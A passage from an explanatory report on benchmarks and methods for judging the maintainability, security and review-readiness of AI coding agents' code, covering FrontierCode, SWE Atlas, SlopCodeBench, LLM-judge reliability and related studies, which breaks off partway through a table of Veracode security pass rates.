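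METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, was the forerunner of this study. It tested one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and the model passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's own researchers, not the maintainers, then reviewed 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of those four had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one didn't properly implement the main functionality.

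METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original work took. The estimate is rough, but it is more informative to a user than a rejection, since a patch that needs 26 minutes of repair can still save time. The earlier finding that no patches were mergeable isn't comparable with the later merge rates. Missing tests counted as a failure in the earlier study, and the human patches for its tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later one.

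### Writing the maintainer's standards down

METR's method needs new reviews for every new model. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, avoids this by having maintainers decide in advance what they would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The work took over 6,000 hours in total, but Cognition can reuse the benchmark for any number of models. The agent gets a short task description and the project's general guidelines, and must infer other expectations from the code.

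Each task has a rubric that divides its criteria into blockers and non-blockers. A blocker is a criterion that a patch must meet before the maintainer would merge it, such as producing the right result or leaving unrelated files unchanged. Non-blockers are qualities the maintainer would like but not insist on, such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

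Suppose the download site's maintainer gives the blockers a total weight of 6, reuse of the existing helper a weight of 3 and clear names a weight of 1. A patch that does everything except reuse the helper scores 0.7. If the maintainer makes reuse a blocker, the same patch scores zero. A model's score depends heavily on which requirements the maintainers make blockers.

Ordinary tests and the project's own build and style checks cover some of the criteria. Lu and colleagues add four other methods:

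- Scope limits specify which files a patch may change and how many lines it may add. A language model can also check that the changes stay within a particular part of a file, such as one function.
- To check the agent's own tests, the grader runs them on the old code, where they must fail. A test that passes both before and after the fix hasn't detected the problem. This is a low bar for a new feature, because any test that calls a function the old code lacks will fail there.
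- When a valid solution uses different function names or error messages from the reference, a language model adapts the tests (or the code under test) to fit it. The tests then run as usual.
- For matters of style and design, a language model reads the patch and grades it against a written criterion.

One of the tasks shows how strict the result can be. It comes from a C++ project whose code prints warnings in many places. The agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` that adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the channel that programs use for problems, and then use it for every warning. Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function, roughly like this:

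```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text today, so no test of the output can distinguish them. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each message will go there, and the rest will still go to standard error. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

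The criticism of the code is fair, and the task said to use the function for every warning. A score of zero is harder to defend as a measure of the patch's usefulness, since one review comment would probably have fixed the problem. Like METR's study, FrontierCode gives the agent no chance to revise.

Rubrics can also be wrong, so the developers test them. Each task's author writes a deliberately bad solution and tries to get it a passing score, then writes a valid but unusual one and checks that it passes. The author also writes four solutions of differing quality and checks whether the scores rank them correctly. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of wrongly accepted solutions than on SWE-bench Pro.

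### FrontierCode scores

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led the first version with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 (the "Main" set) and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. Version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the agent made unfair use of the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Version 2.0 followed in October, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) sets its scores beside those from 1.1:

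| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 (Main) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

Scores from different versions are not comparable. The tasks in 2.0 come from 55% more repositories and include security and performance work, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in 1.1. The 2.0 tasks also have 43% more blockers, which lowers scores even if the agents' work is just as good. If a patch has an independent 95% chance of meeting each blocker, it will meet all ten blockers 60% of the time, but all fourteen only 49% of the time. Because the versions differ, the rise from Claude Opus 4.8's 34.3% on the first version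 to Claude Opus 5.5's 54.6% on the second can't all be credited to the model.

Comparisons within a version are more informative. In 1.1, only 11 points separate the eight models, but in 2.0 the top two are well ahead of the rest. Cognition attributes part of this to new criteria for "thoroughness", which cover what an agent should infer from the task and the code. For example, if the task describes a bug in one place and a parallel piece of code has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

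Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding agent called Devin and trains its own models, including SWE-2, which *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted with its 1.1 score. SWE-2 then dropped from third of the eight models to sixth in 2.0. Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition trained SWE-2, dropped by almost the same amount, so the fall may not mean that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older benchmark. Cognition also published the lower score, which counts in its favour.

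The bigger limitation is that Cognition keeps the tasks private. This sensibly guards against models learning the answers, which undermined SWE-bench Verified, but outsiders can't check whether the blockers are reasonable or how often the grading is wrong. Epoch AI also lists the scores, but it takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so its listing isn't an independent test.

### A rubric of yes-or-no questions

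*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, uses a simpler kind of rubric. It includes 70 refactoring tasks, in which the agent has to reorganise existing code without changing its behaviour. Each task has, on average, 18 tests and 17.4 rubric items. Each item is a yes-or-no question about the patch, such as whether it moved a duplicated component into a shared package. To succeed, a patch must pass the tests and meet every "must-have" item. These items cover making the structural change itself, removing old code and avoiding specific mistakes. Items about documentation don't affect the result.

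With tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. With the rubric, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code did best, passing 48.57%, followed by GPT-5.4 in Codex at 44.29%. Agents often left the work unfinished. In one task, from the load-testing tool k6, the agent had to replace a two-step procedure with a single method and delete the parts that were no longer needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but didn't delete the old ones. It also failed a hidden test because its method ran the code again on each call instead of returning the stored result.

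The instructions for that task explicitly asked for the deletion. SWE Atlas's refactoring scores therefore mostly measure whether agents make the quality improvements they were asked to make, while FrontierCode leaves more for the agent to infer. Even with explicit instructions, the best agents failed more than half the time.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

Both benchmarks use a language model to apply at least some of their criteria. Raghavendra and colleagues tested theirs by comparing its answers with people's on 200 rubric items. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

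κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, agreement on 94% of items gives a kappa of 0.88. Claude Opus 4.5, which they chose as the judge, had a kappa of 0.88, and the other two models they tried had 0.78 and 0.84. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same answer in all five repeats for 99.2% of items, although these items came from a different part of the benchmark, in which agents answer questions about code.

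This is good agreement, but small errors add up when every must-have item has to pass. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of the items that a patch meets, a perfect patch with 15 must-have items will fail 26% of the time. A judge may also favour models from its own family, and the top refactoring score did go to another Claude model. But three newer judges from different companies mostly agreed with each other (kappas of 0.74 to 0.84), so any effect is probably modest.

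Judges do much worse when they have to rate quality in general. In one study that Kadam cites, models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java code and 0.02 for Python. The Java figure means the scores account for about 6% of the variation in people's ratings. An older statistical model without an LLM reached 0.31 on the same Java code.

Superficial features can also sway a judge. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether short programs were correct, then made edits that didn't affect what the programs did and asked again. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected 84.8% of the faulty Java programs, but only 65.5% after the researchers added a comment calling the code correct. GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of the correct Java programs, but only 59.8% when a comment misdescribed the task. Telling the judges to write test cases first didn't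 solve the problem.

These models are old, and they were judging correctness, not quality. A misleading comment is a fault in code that someone has to maintain, so a judge of quality would be right to mark it down. The results for variable names are more worrying. When Moon and colleagues replaced the names with random strings of 24 letters, which makes code much harder to read, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more lenient, rejecting 66.7% of the faulty C++ programs, down from 79.3%.

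The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, had models choose the better of two pieces of code and added irrelevant cues to the prompt. With a distracting cue, one GPT-based judge's accuracy at choosing between sets of unit tests fell from 77.46% to 62.51%, although the tests hadn't changed. They recommend showing each pair in both orders, varying the prompt in controlled ways, and reporting how much the verdicts change. Swapping the order exposes a preference for whichever answer comes first, but not a preference for long or heavily commented code.

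A judge's consistency isn't enough reason to trust its scores either. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), five of nine models gave the same code the same scores every time, and the two classes with rich documentation got the highest scores. A judge that always rewards comments would be just as consistent. *Back to the Future* (2026) includes a more revealing check, in which researchers deliberately make code less readable and see whether the score falls. Evaluators could do the same for any judge with little effort.

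The most promising remedy is to ask narrower questions. The high kappas in SWE Atlas and the low correlations for readability come from different tasks and aren't on the same scale, but the contrast is large and makes sense, because reading the code is mostly enough to tell whether a patch deleted an old function, while readability is a matter of opinion. With a detailed rubric, the expert makes the difficult judgement when writing the criteria, and the LLM only has to check them. But an expert must write a new rubric for each task, so detailed rubrics don't help much with a company's everyday patches. The added detail also doesn't make a rubric safe as a training target, and Raghavendra and colleagues warn that future models may overfit to theirs.

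### How far to trust the humans

Kadam recommends calibrating LLM judges against people, controlling for length and presentation, and having people review a sample of the code. But according to *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), people are an imperfect standard too, because individual raters in earlier studies had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average readability score. The LLM judges' 0.25 is therefore better compared with about 0.5 than with 1, though only roughly, because the figures come from different collections of code.

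Averaging several reviewers helps. If each rating is a shared opinion plus independent noise, and one rater has a correlation r with the shared opinion, then the average of n raters has a correlation of

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²)

With r = 0.5, four raters reach about 0.76 and ten reach about 0.88. METR had one maintainer review each patch, so its averages over hundreds of patches are much more reliable than any single verdict. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the reviewers share, such as a common dislike of code that looks machine-written.

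Maintainers also miss defects. All the memory flaws in SecureVibeBench come from changes that human developers made to real projects, and a reviewer who only reads a web page's code won't hear what a screen reader announces. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the patch that the project merged, partly because Cognition's audits often found subtle problems in the merged version. During one audit, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the project's own code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

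## Judging code by how it takes later changes

A maintainer who rejects a patch as badly structured is predicting that later changes will be slow or go wrong. Some researchers measure this directly by making later changes and seeing how difficult they are. This approach fits the ISO standard's definition of maintainability. Most of the difficulty arises only when a requirement changes, so it can't be measured from a single finished patch.

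### One edit or six

Suppose the download site offers six kinds of report, and an agent has to write the functions that name the downloaded files. One solution puts the format in a shared function:

```python
def file_name(kind, date):
    return f"{kind}-{date:%d-%m-%Y}.csv"

def sales_file(date):
    return file_name("sales", date)
```

The other repeats the format in each of the six functions:

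```python
def sales_file(date):
    return f"sales-{date:%d-%m-%Y}.csv"
```

Suppose two versions of a program produce the same file names and pass the same tests, but one keeps the naming code in one shared place and the other repeats it in six. Then the company asks for the year to come first, so that the files sort by date. The shared version needs one edit and the other needs six. If each edit has an independent 95% chance of being right, the change succeeds 95% of the time in the shared version but only 74% (0.95⁶) in the other. A capable agent that searches the whole codebase might still find all six places easily, so the actual difference depends on who makes the change.

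### Making an agent extend its own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets an empty folder and a specification of the program's outward behaviour, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints. The agent decides how to organise the code, and hidden tests check the result. At each later checkpoint, the agent gets new requirements and its existing code, but not the earlier conversation. It never knows in advance what later checkpoints will require.

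In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The tool starts with text searches in Python files, then has to support JavaScript and C++. Later checkpoints add searches by code structure, automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the first version will have to undo them.

A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all its tests and those from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models in the paper, solving 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model solved a whole problem. The rule is harsh because an early mistake that the agent never repairs makes every later checkpoint fail. When tests from earlier checkpoints are left out, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints. It passed the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, at 66.8% of checkpoints.

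Orlanski and colleagues also track two measures of the code itself. "Structural erosion" is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. They give each function f a mass, based on its cyclomatic complexity CC and its number of source lines SLOC:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

erosion = (mass of functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 64 lines, and two functions that each have a complexity of 4 and 16 lines. Their masses are 96, 16 and 16, so erosion is 96/128 = 0.75. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

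Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to the same main function, whose complexity grew from 13 to 92 over eight checkpoints. For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories and sampled up to 30 versions from each one's history:

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
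| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The difference in levels is large, and it holds for hobby projects as well as famous ones. The difference in rates is harder to interpret because the steps aren't comparable. An agent's step adds a whole set of features to a small program, while a repository's step is the interval between two sampled versions of a program that may be very large.

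Instructions to write better code improved its initial quality but mostly didn't slow its decline. A prompt listing habits to avoid, such as oversized functions and unnecessary checks, cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, but GPT-5.5 also solved 11 fewer checkpoints with it. Across the prompts and models, quality still worsened by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The exception was GPT-5.4 with the list of habits to avoid, where the code improved between the first and last checkpoints.

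Newer models have barely raised the main score. GPT-6 Astra had the best result on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard in November 2026, at 16.3%, or 32 checkpoints. That is three more than GPT-5.5, a difference so small that it could be luck. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity was 0.16, half of GPT-5.5's and slightly below the human average, but its erosion was higher, at 0.56.

The score has moved surprisingly little while the same models have improved so much on other coding benchmarks. Extending one's own code may be unusually hard, but some hidden tests may also check behaviour that nobody could infer from the specification, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Under the strict rule, one such test would cause its own checkpoint and every later one to fail. Orlanski and colleagues reviewed their tests for ambiguity, which makes such tests less likely but doesn't rule them out.

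### Whether erosion makes the next change harder

Programs with more erosion hardly fare worse at the next checkpoint, although they should if erosion measures maintainability. Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion has a correlation of −0.02 with the next checkpoint's pass rate and 0.17 with its cost. Program length correlates more strongly with both, at −0.21 and 0.50.

So the rise in erosion is not good evidence that the agents' code became harder for agents to change. It may still matter to people, who have to read those large functions, but the study didn't test that. The cost of a checkpoint is more direct evidence, and it rose 2.2-fold on average from the first to the last. But that may be because later checkpoints are harder and leave the agent with more code to read.

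### Checking for a structure that suits the next change

In *Needle in the Repo* (NITR), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) check whether code is structured to make future changes easy. They wrote 21 small C++ codebases, or "probes", covering nine aspects of maintainability, including keeping a change local, reusing existing code, separating responsibilities and limiting dependencies between modules. Each probe has hidden functional tests and hidden structural checks, and a solution must pass both. Eleven probes involve several changes in a row.

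In one of these, the agent has to extend a function called `add` to more and more types of number. Of the 23 configurations (a configuration is a model run either as an agent or by direct queries), 17 wrote a separate definition for each type:

```cpp
int   add(int a, int b)     { return a + b; }
float add(float a, float b) { return a + b; }
```

These solutions passed every functional test but failed the structural check, which looks for one generic definition that covers all types:

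```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

Over all 483 attempts, 36.2% passed both kinds of check. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both run as agents, did best, passing 12 of the 21 probes (57.1%). The pass rate was 53.5% on probes with one change and 20.6% on those with several. Probes on limiting dependencies had the lowest pass rate, 4.3%, but there are only two of them. Another 13.3% of attempts worked but failed the structural check, so about 27% of the working solutions had a structure that Zhu and colleagues consider wrong.

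The standard Zhu and colleagues use is sometimes debatable. Some C++ programmers would prefer four one-line definitions, which are easy to read, to a generic version that also accepts unintended types, such as text strings. Some of the checks just search for text. One probe, which no configuration solved, asks for a new way to enter search filters, and its check treats certain number-parsing functions as a sign that the agent duplicated existing code. Zhu and colleagues tried their checks on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, which should catch the worst errors in the checks. The agents couldn't compile or run anything, and 8.7% of attempts failed to build, so the scores probably understate what agents achieve in normal use.

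### Pass rates after a change

Other benchmarks rely more on whether the changed program works. *MaintainCoder* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2025) introduces MaintainBench, a set of over 500 Python tasks built from existing programming problems. After a system solves the original problem, the requirements change in one of four ways: a new feature, a different interface, a different data structure or stricter error handling. The same model then modifies every system's code. Wang and colleagues treat a high pass rate after the change and a small amount of edited code as evidence of maintainability. The problems are short and each change is a single step, so the benchmark can't show how maintenance difficulties build up over time.

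*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from the histories of real projects. An agent starts with an old version and works towards passing the tests of a later one, on average 233 days newer. In each of up to 20 rounds, an "architect" agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a "programmer" agent implements them. The original benchmark had 100 tasks, and *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a release with 226.

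For Chen and colleagues, the evidence of maintainability is that the code keeps passing more tests as the rounds go on. If aᵢ is the share of the original gap in passing tests that the agents have closed after round i, the score is

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

where a γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one pair of agents closes 60% of the gap in the first round and then stops, while another reaches 20%, 60% and 100%. Over three rounds, both score 0.60 with γ = 1, but with γ = 2 the second pair scores 0.77. That pair may have written code that was easier to extend, or it may simply have worked more slowly and steadily. The score can't distinguish these explanations.

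Regression counts, which record when a change breaks a test that used to pass, are easier to interpret. Most of the 20 models caused at least one regression in over three-quarters of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided regressions in more than half. But people wrote much of the code the agents were changing, so these failures reflect how carefully agents work more than how maintainable their own code is.

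### Chosen changes and costly runs

Whoever designs a benchmark chooses the changes, and that choice can decide which solution looks better. If the company in the earlier example wanted a new format only for payroll files, both versions would need one edit. Orlanski and colleagues wrote problems to test design decisions and dropped those that didn't, so rigid designs probably do worse on their changes than they would in ordinary work. Unused flexibility makes code harder to read, so preparing for every possible change isn't a good answer. Taking changes from real project histories, as SWE-CI does, makes the choice less arbitrary.

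Long runs are also expensive. One run of SlopCodeBench with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $621. Snorkel AI lists a cost of $7.91 per checkpoint for Claude Fable 5.1, which comes to about $1,550 for a full run. Few evaluators will repeat such runs often enough to distinguish small differences from chance.

An agent may fail at the fifth checkpoint because its earlier code is bad or because the checkpoint is too hard for it. If agents only extend their own code, evaluators cannot tell which is the cause.

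### Swapping the author

The solution is to have each agent extend the other's code as well as its own. Suppose two agents, A and B, complete the same later changes at these rates:

| | A makes the change | B makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from A's code | 60% | 40% |
| Starting from B's code | 50% | 30% |

If each agent worked only on its own code, A would score 60% and the other agent 30%. The full table shows that 20 points of this gap come from A's greater skill at making changes and only 10 from its better code.

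In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran part of this design, comparing code by agents with code by people. For each of 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and three similar benchmarks, they removed the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent write them again. They kept the new code only if it passed the project's existing tests without already solving the task. The same agent then attempted the task twice, once starting from its own code and once from the human code.

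Agents usually did worse on their own code than on human code. Across four models and four benchmarks, their success rate was lower on their own code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, higher in three and equal in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. In 454 cases only one of the two attempts succeeded, and 64.3% of those successes were on human code. A split this uneven would very rarely occur by chance, even accounting for the many tasks the models shared.

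Differences in complexity and length between the two starting versions did not predict which attempt would succeed, much as erosion did not predict trouble in SlopCodeBench. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checks inputs or handles errors. For example, the human version might raise an error when a value is missing, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. Patel and colleagues used an LLM judge to trace the failures, and it directly attributed about a fifth of those it examined to such a difference.

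In those cases, the agent's code already behaved differently and the existing tests had missed it, which is a separate problem from the code being hard to change. The models may also have seen the human code in training, since these are public projects. Both effects would exaggerate the maintainability gap. But the agents only filled in functions within a human design, so the experiment couldn't detect bad decisions about a program's overall structure.

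Nobody seems to have filled in the whole table for several agents. Wang and colleagues come close, because they have the same model modify everyone's code, but their programs are small. *Handoff Debt* (2026) and *The Handoff Tax* (2026) study one model taking over another's unfinished task, but they measure completion and cost, not maintainability. Snorkel AI also lists LibraryDesignBench, which tests how well agents design libraries for other agents to use. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 48.9%, but the benchmark tests whether other agents can use the libraries, which is easier than changing them.

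Patel and colleagues also left out human developers working on agents' code, because they would have had to recruit many developers. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds and update six copies of a format with one search, so code that is easy for an agent to change may still be hard for a person to change.

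## The view that good tests and better models are enough

If agents make most of the later changes, it may not matter that a person would struggle with the code. Some developers already work on this assumption. They check what a program does without reading most of its source, and they expect that newer models will be able to change the code earlier ones wrote. If they are right, teams don't need most of the scanners, rubrics and reviews described so far.

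### Developers who ship code they haven't read

The programmer Simon Willison compares a coding agent to another team in the same organisation. When that team hands over an image-resizing service, he reads the documentation, resizes some images and starts building on the service. He looks at the code only if he runs into bugs or poor performance. He has started to treat agents' code the same way, as a "semi-black box". The comparison is persuasive because programmers already depend on libraries and operating systems whose code they have never read.

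Others go further. Umans' *Shipping Solo With AI Agents Without Reading the Code* describes people who work alone and judge the result by its behaviour. One of them, Ben Tossell, doesn't present himself as a traditional engineer. He watches the agent's output, runs the program, and tries again when he hits problems. He throws many prototypes away. Willison also quotes the makers of Spawn, a virtual world that players change by describing what they want. The makers' agents change the live code directly and ship it hourly, and about 60% of the work starts from an error in the running product.

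Starting over is also easier when code takes little effort to produce. The developer Christoph Nakazawa sometimes ends an agent's session and starts a new one instead of repairing a bad attempt. He also sometimes ships code without studying it closely, but only if the tests and structure look fine and the code is in a less critical area that he can easily change.

This view combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

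- Everything that matters about a program shows in its behaviour, so good enough tests can check it.
- Tidy source code matters less when agents maintain it, because they can work with messy code or replace it.
- More capable models write better code without being asked.

Even developers sympathetic to this view set limits. Willison is still uncomfortable with leaving code unread because an agent, unlike a human team, can't be accountable for its work or build a reputation. Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Quality* that developers who say they can skip reading the code are really saying that the stakes are low, for example because the program has no users. When the stakes are higher, he wants either a person to read every change or automatic constraints to do that job.

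### Whether everything that matters shows in behaviour

This claim is right in principle for security, speed and accessibility. The attacks, timing runs and browser journeys in earlier sections are tests of behaviour that a team could add to its own test suite, so the dispute is about who will write them.

Willison wants every change to come with an automated test that fails if someone removes the change, and he also tests by hand. These are good practices, but they mainly confirm that the new feature works, so the download function would still pass.

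Agents could write the missing tests, but they tend to overlook the same dangers in the tests as in the code, as Kimi K3 did with its import service. Code that passes functional tests can also be insecure. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a study, funded by the security company Checkmarx, of four recent models on 200 tasks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw that the task targeted. Even with the most favourable pairing of those figures (36% out of 83%), more than half of each model's working answers were insecure.

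Spawn's makers rely on faults showing up in the running product. This works for crashes and slow pages, which produce errors and measurements that an agent can read. But when the download function sends a private file to the wrong person, the server records a successful download. A blind user who can't find the text box may leave without reporting the problem. Tossell calls the bugs he runs into "knowledge gaps", but such gaps can also keep people from noticing bugs. Someone who doesn't know that a file name can be dangerous won't think to test for it, and may never see the damage.

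The claim doesn't hold for maintainability, as the copied helper function showed. Developers who rely on tests alone must therefore also show that messy code no longer causes trouble.

### Whether agents need tidy code

One argument for ignoring the source code is that hardly anyone reads a compiler's output, so perhaps nobody will need to read an agent's. The developer softwaredoug (2026), in *write code*, rejects the comparison and thinks agents are more like new interns. A compiler translates a precise language, whereas an agent gets an imprecise request in English. Programmers normally go back to the source when they want to change a compiled program, but an agent has to read the existing code, which may be a mess left by an earlier agent.

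Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, tested whether that mess matters. They took 5,000 working Python solutions to programming contests, each 60 to 120 lines long, and scored them with CodeHealth, which rates a file from 1 to 10 by the number and severity of its code smells. Half the files were "healthy", with a score of at least 9. The researchers asked each model to make the code cleaner without changing its behaviour, then ran the contest's tests. The table shows how often the edit broke a test. The ratio is the rate for healthy code divided by the rate for unhealthy code, so a value below 1 means that edits to healthy code broke tests less often.

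| Model | Healthy code | Unhealthy code | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 0.85 (0.81–0.89) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 0.75 (0.71–0.79) |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 0.80 (0.75–0.85) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% | 0.76 (0.71–0.82) |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.8% | 0.69 (0.63–0.77) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 0.83 (0.61–1.12) |
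| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% | 0.73 (0.41–1.31) |

The five mid-sized models clearly did better on healthy code. The last two rows show no significant difference, but this is weak support for the view that strong agents can handle messy code. The ratios in those rows are about the same as those of the weaker models, and the intervals are wide because Borg and colleagues used only 1,000 files for these two, to save money. If Claude Code's true rates are the ones in the table, detecting the difference reliably would take about 3,500 files in each group, seven times as many as they used. So the study doesn't settle whether tidy code helps strong agents, though it does suggest that any benefit is small in absolute terms, at one or two fewer broken files per hundred for Claude Code.

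Claude Code's low rates are also partly due to its cautious edits, which mostly renamed variables and adjusted formatting. Over 60% of the edits that passed the tests left the CodeHealth score unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 without the agent software broke more files but also improved far more.

The results for the mid-sized models have a weakness too, because some of the extra failures on unhealthy files may come from the size of the edit. Unhealthy files give a model more to clean up, and bigger edits have more chances to go wrong. CodeHealth also predicted individual failures poorly. Simple prediction rules that used it along with two other measures scored only 0.54 to 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Several of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, although they also published the unfavourable results.

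Other evidence on tidiness is no stronger. Erosion in SlopCodeBench and complexity in Patel and colleagues' experiment were both weak predictors of agents' failures. Agents seem to be affected more by what the existing code does, including how it handles errors and how secure it is, than by how tidy it looks.

Replacing the code would avoid the problem of maintaining it, but only if the team can say what the replacement must do. Much of that knowledge may exist only in the old code, as it did in the migration where an agent missed rules hidden in optional parameters. Suppose users rely on 200 details of a program's behaviour and the tests cover 190 of them. If a rewrite has an independent 90% chance of preserving each of the other ten, it has only about a 35% chance of preserving them all. Rewriting makes most sense for prototypes and for patches that nobody uses yet, which is roughly how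 Tossell and Nakazawa use it.

### Whether better models write better code unasked

The best evidence for this claim is Kadam's comparison of thirteen models in October 2026. Kadam measured capability by success on programming contests held after 1 July 2026, so the models couldn't have seen the problems in training. Kadam also measured the quality of the models' code, without asking them to write good code.

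| Models | Contest problems solved | Working and secure, CWEval | Working and secure, BaxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three closed models | 67–70% | 73–75% | 56–59% |
| Seven leading open-weight models | 41–62% | 57–69% | 40–52% |
| Three smaller open-weight models | 22–28% | 45–49% | 26–33% |

Contest success correlated positively with CWEval score (0.95), BaxBench score (0.97) and an LLM judge's ratings (0.90), and negatively with maintainability warnings per 1,000 lines (−0.96). The pattern held for agents working on whole projects, where success on DeepSWE correlated positively with FrontierCode score (0.91) and negatively with erosion in SlopCodeBench (−0.97). Default speed was the exception, as described earlier.

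These correlations are impressive, but it is easy to read too much into them. The thirteen models range from small to very large, and a range that wide tends to produce high correlations. A program counts toward the security score only if it works, so the scores would rise with capability even if working programs were no safer. The main judge, Claude Opus 5.5, was also one of the models tested. The maintainability warnings avoid the last two problems and show the same pattern.

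A high correlation also doesn't mean that the problem will soon disappear. Between the bottom and top groups in the table, the BaxBench score rises by about 0.64 points for each extra point of contest success. If that rate held, a model that solved every contest problem would score about 78%, and more than a fifth of its applications would still be broken or insecure. The rate may well change, but for models to do better than that, further gains in contest success would have to raise the score by more than they have so far.

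### Veracode's flat line

Veracode, a company that sells security testing, has reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four types of flaw. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment, with no mention of security. Veracode uses its own static scanner to judge whether the code is secure. It doesn't attack the programs, and it tests models without agent software.

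According to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the average pass rate was 55% in the company's first report, in July 2025, and 56% a year later, by which time it had tested more than 100 models. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) concludes that progress has stalled, and recommends several Veracode products. At the end of October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol highest at 73%.

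Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, tried to reconcile the new average with the results by type of flaw and couldn't. The same problem affects the earlier rounds:

| Pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
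| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Average of the four | 49.0% | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Reported overall average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

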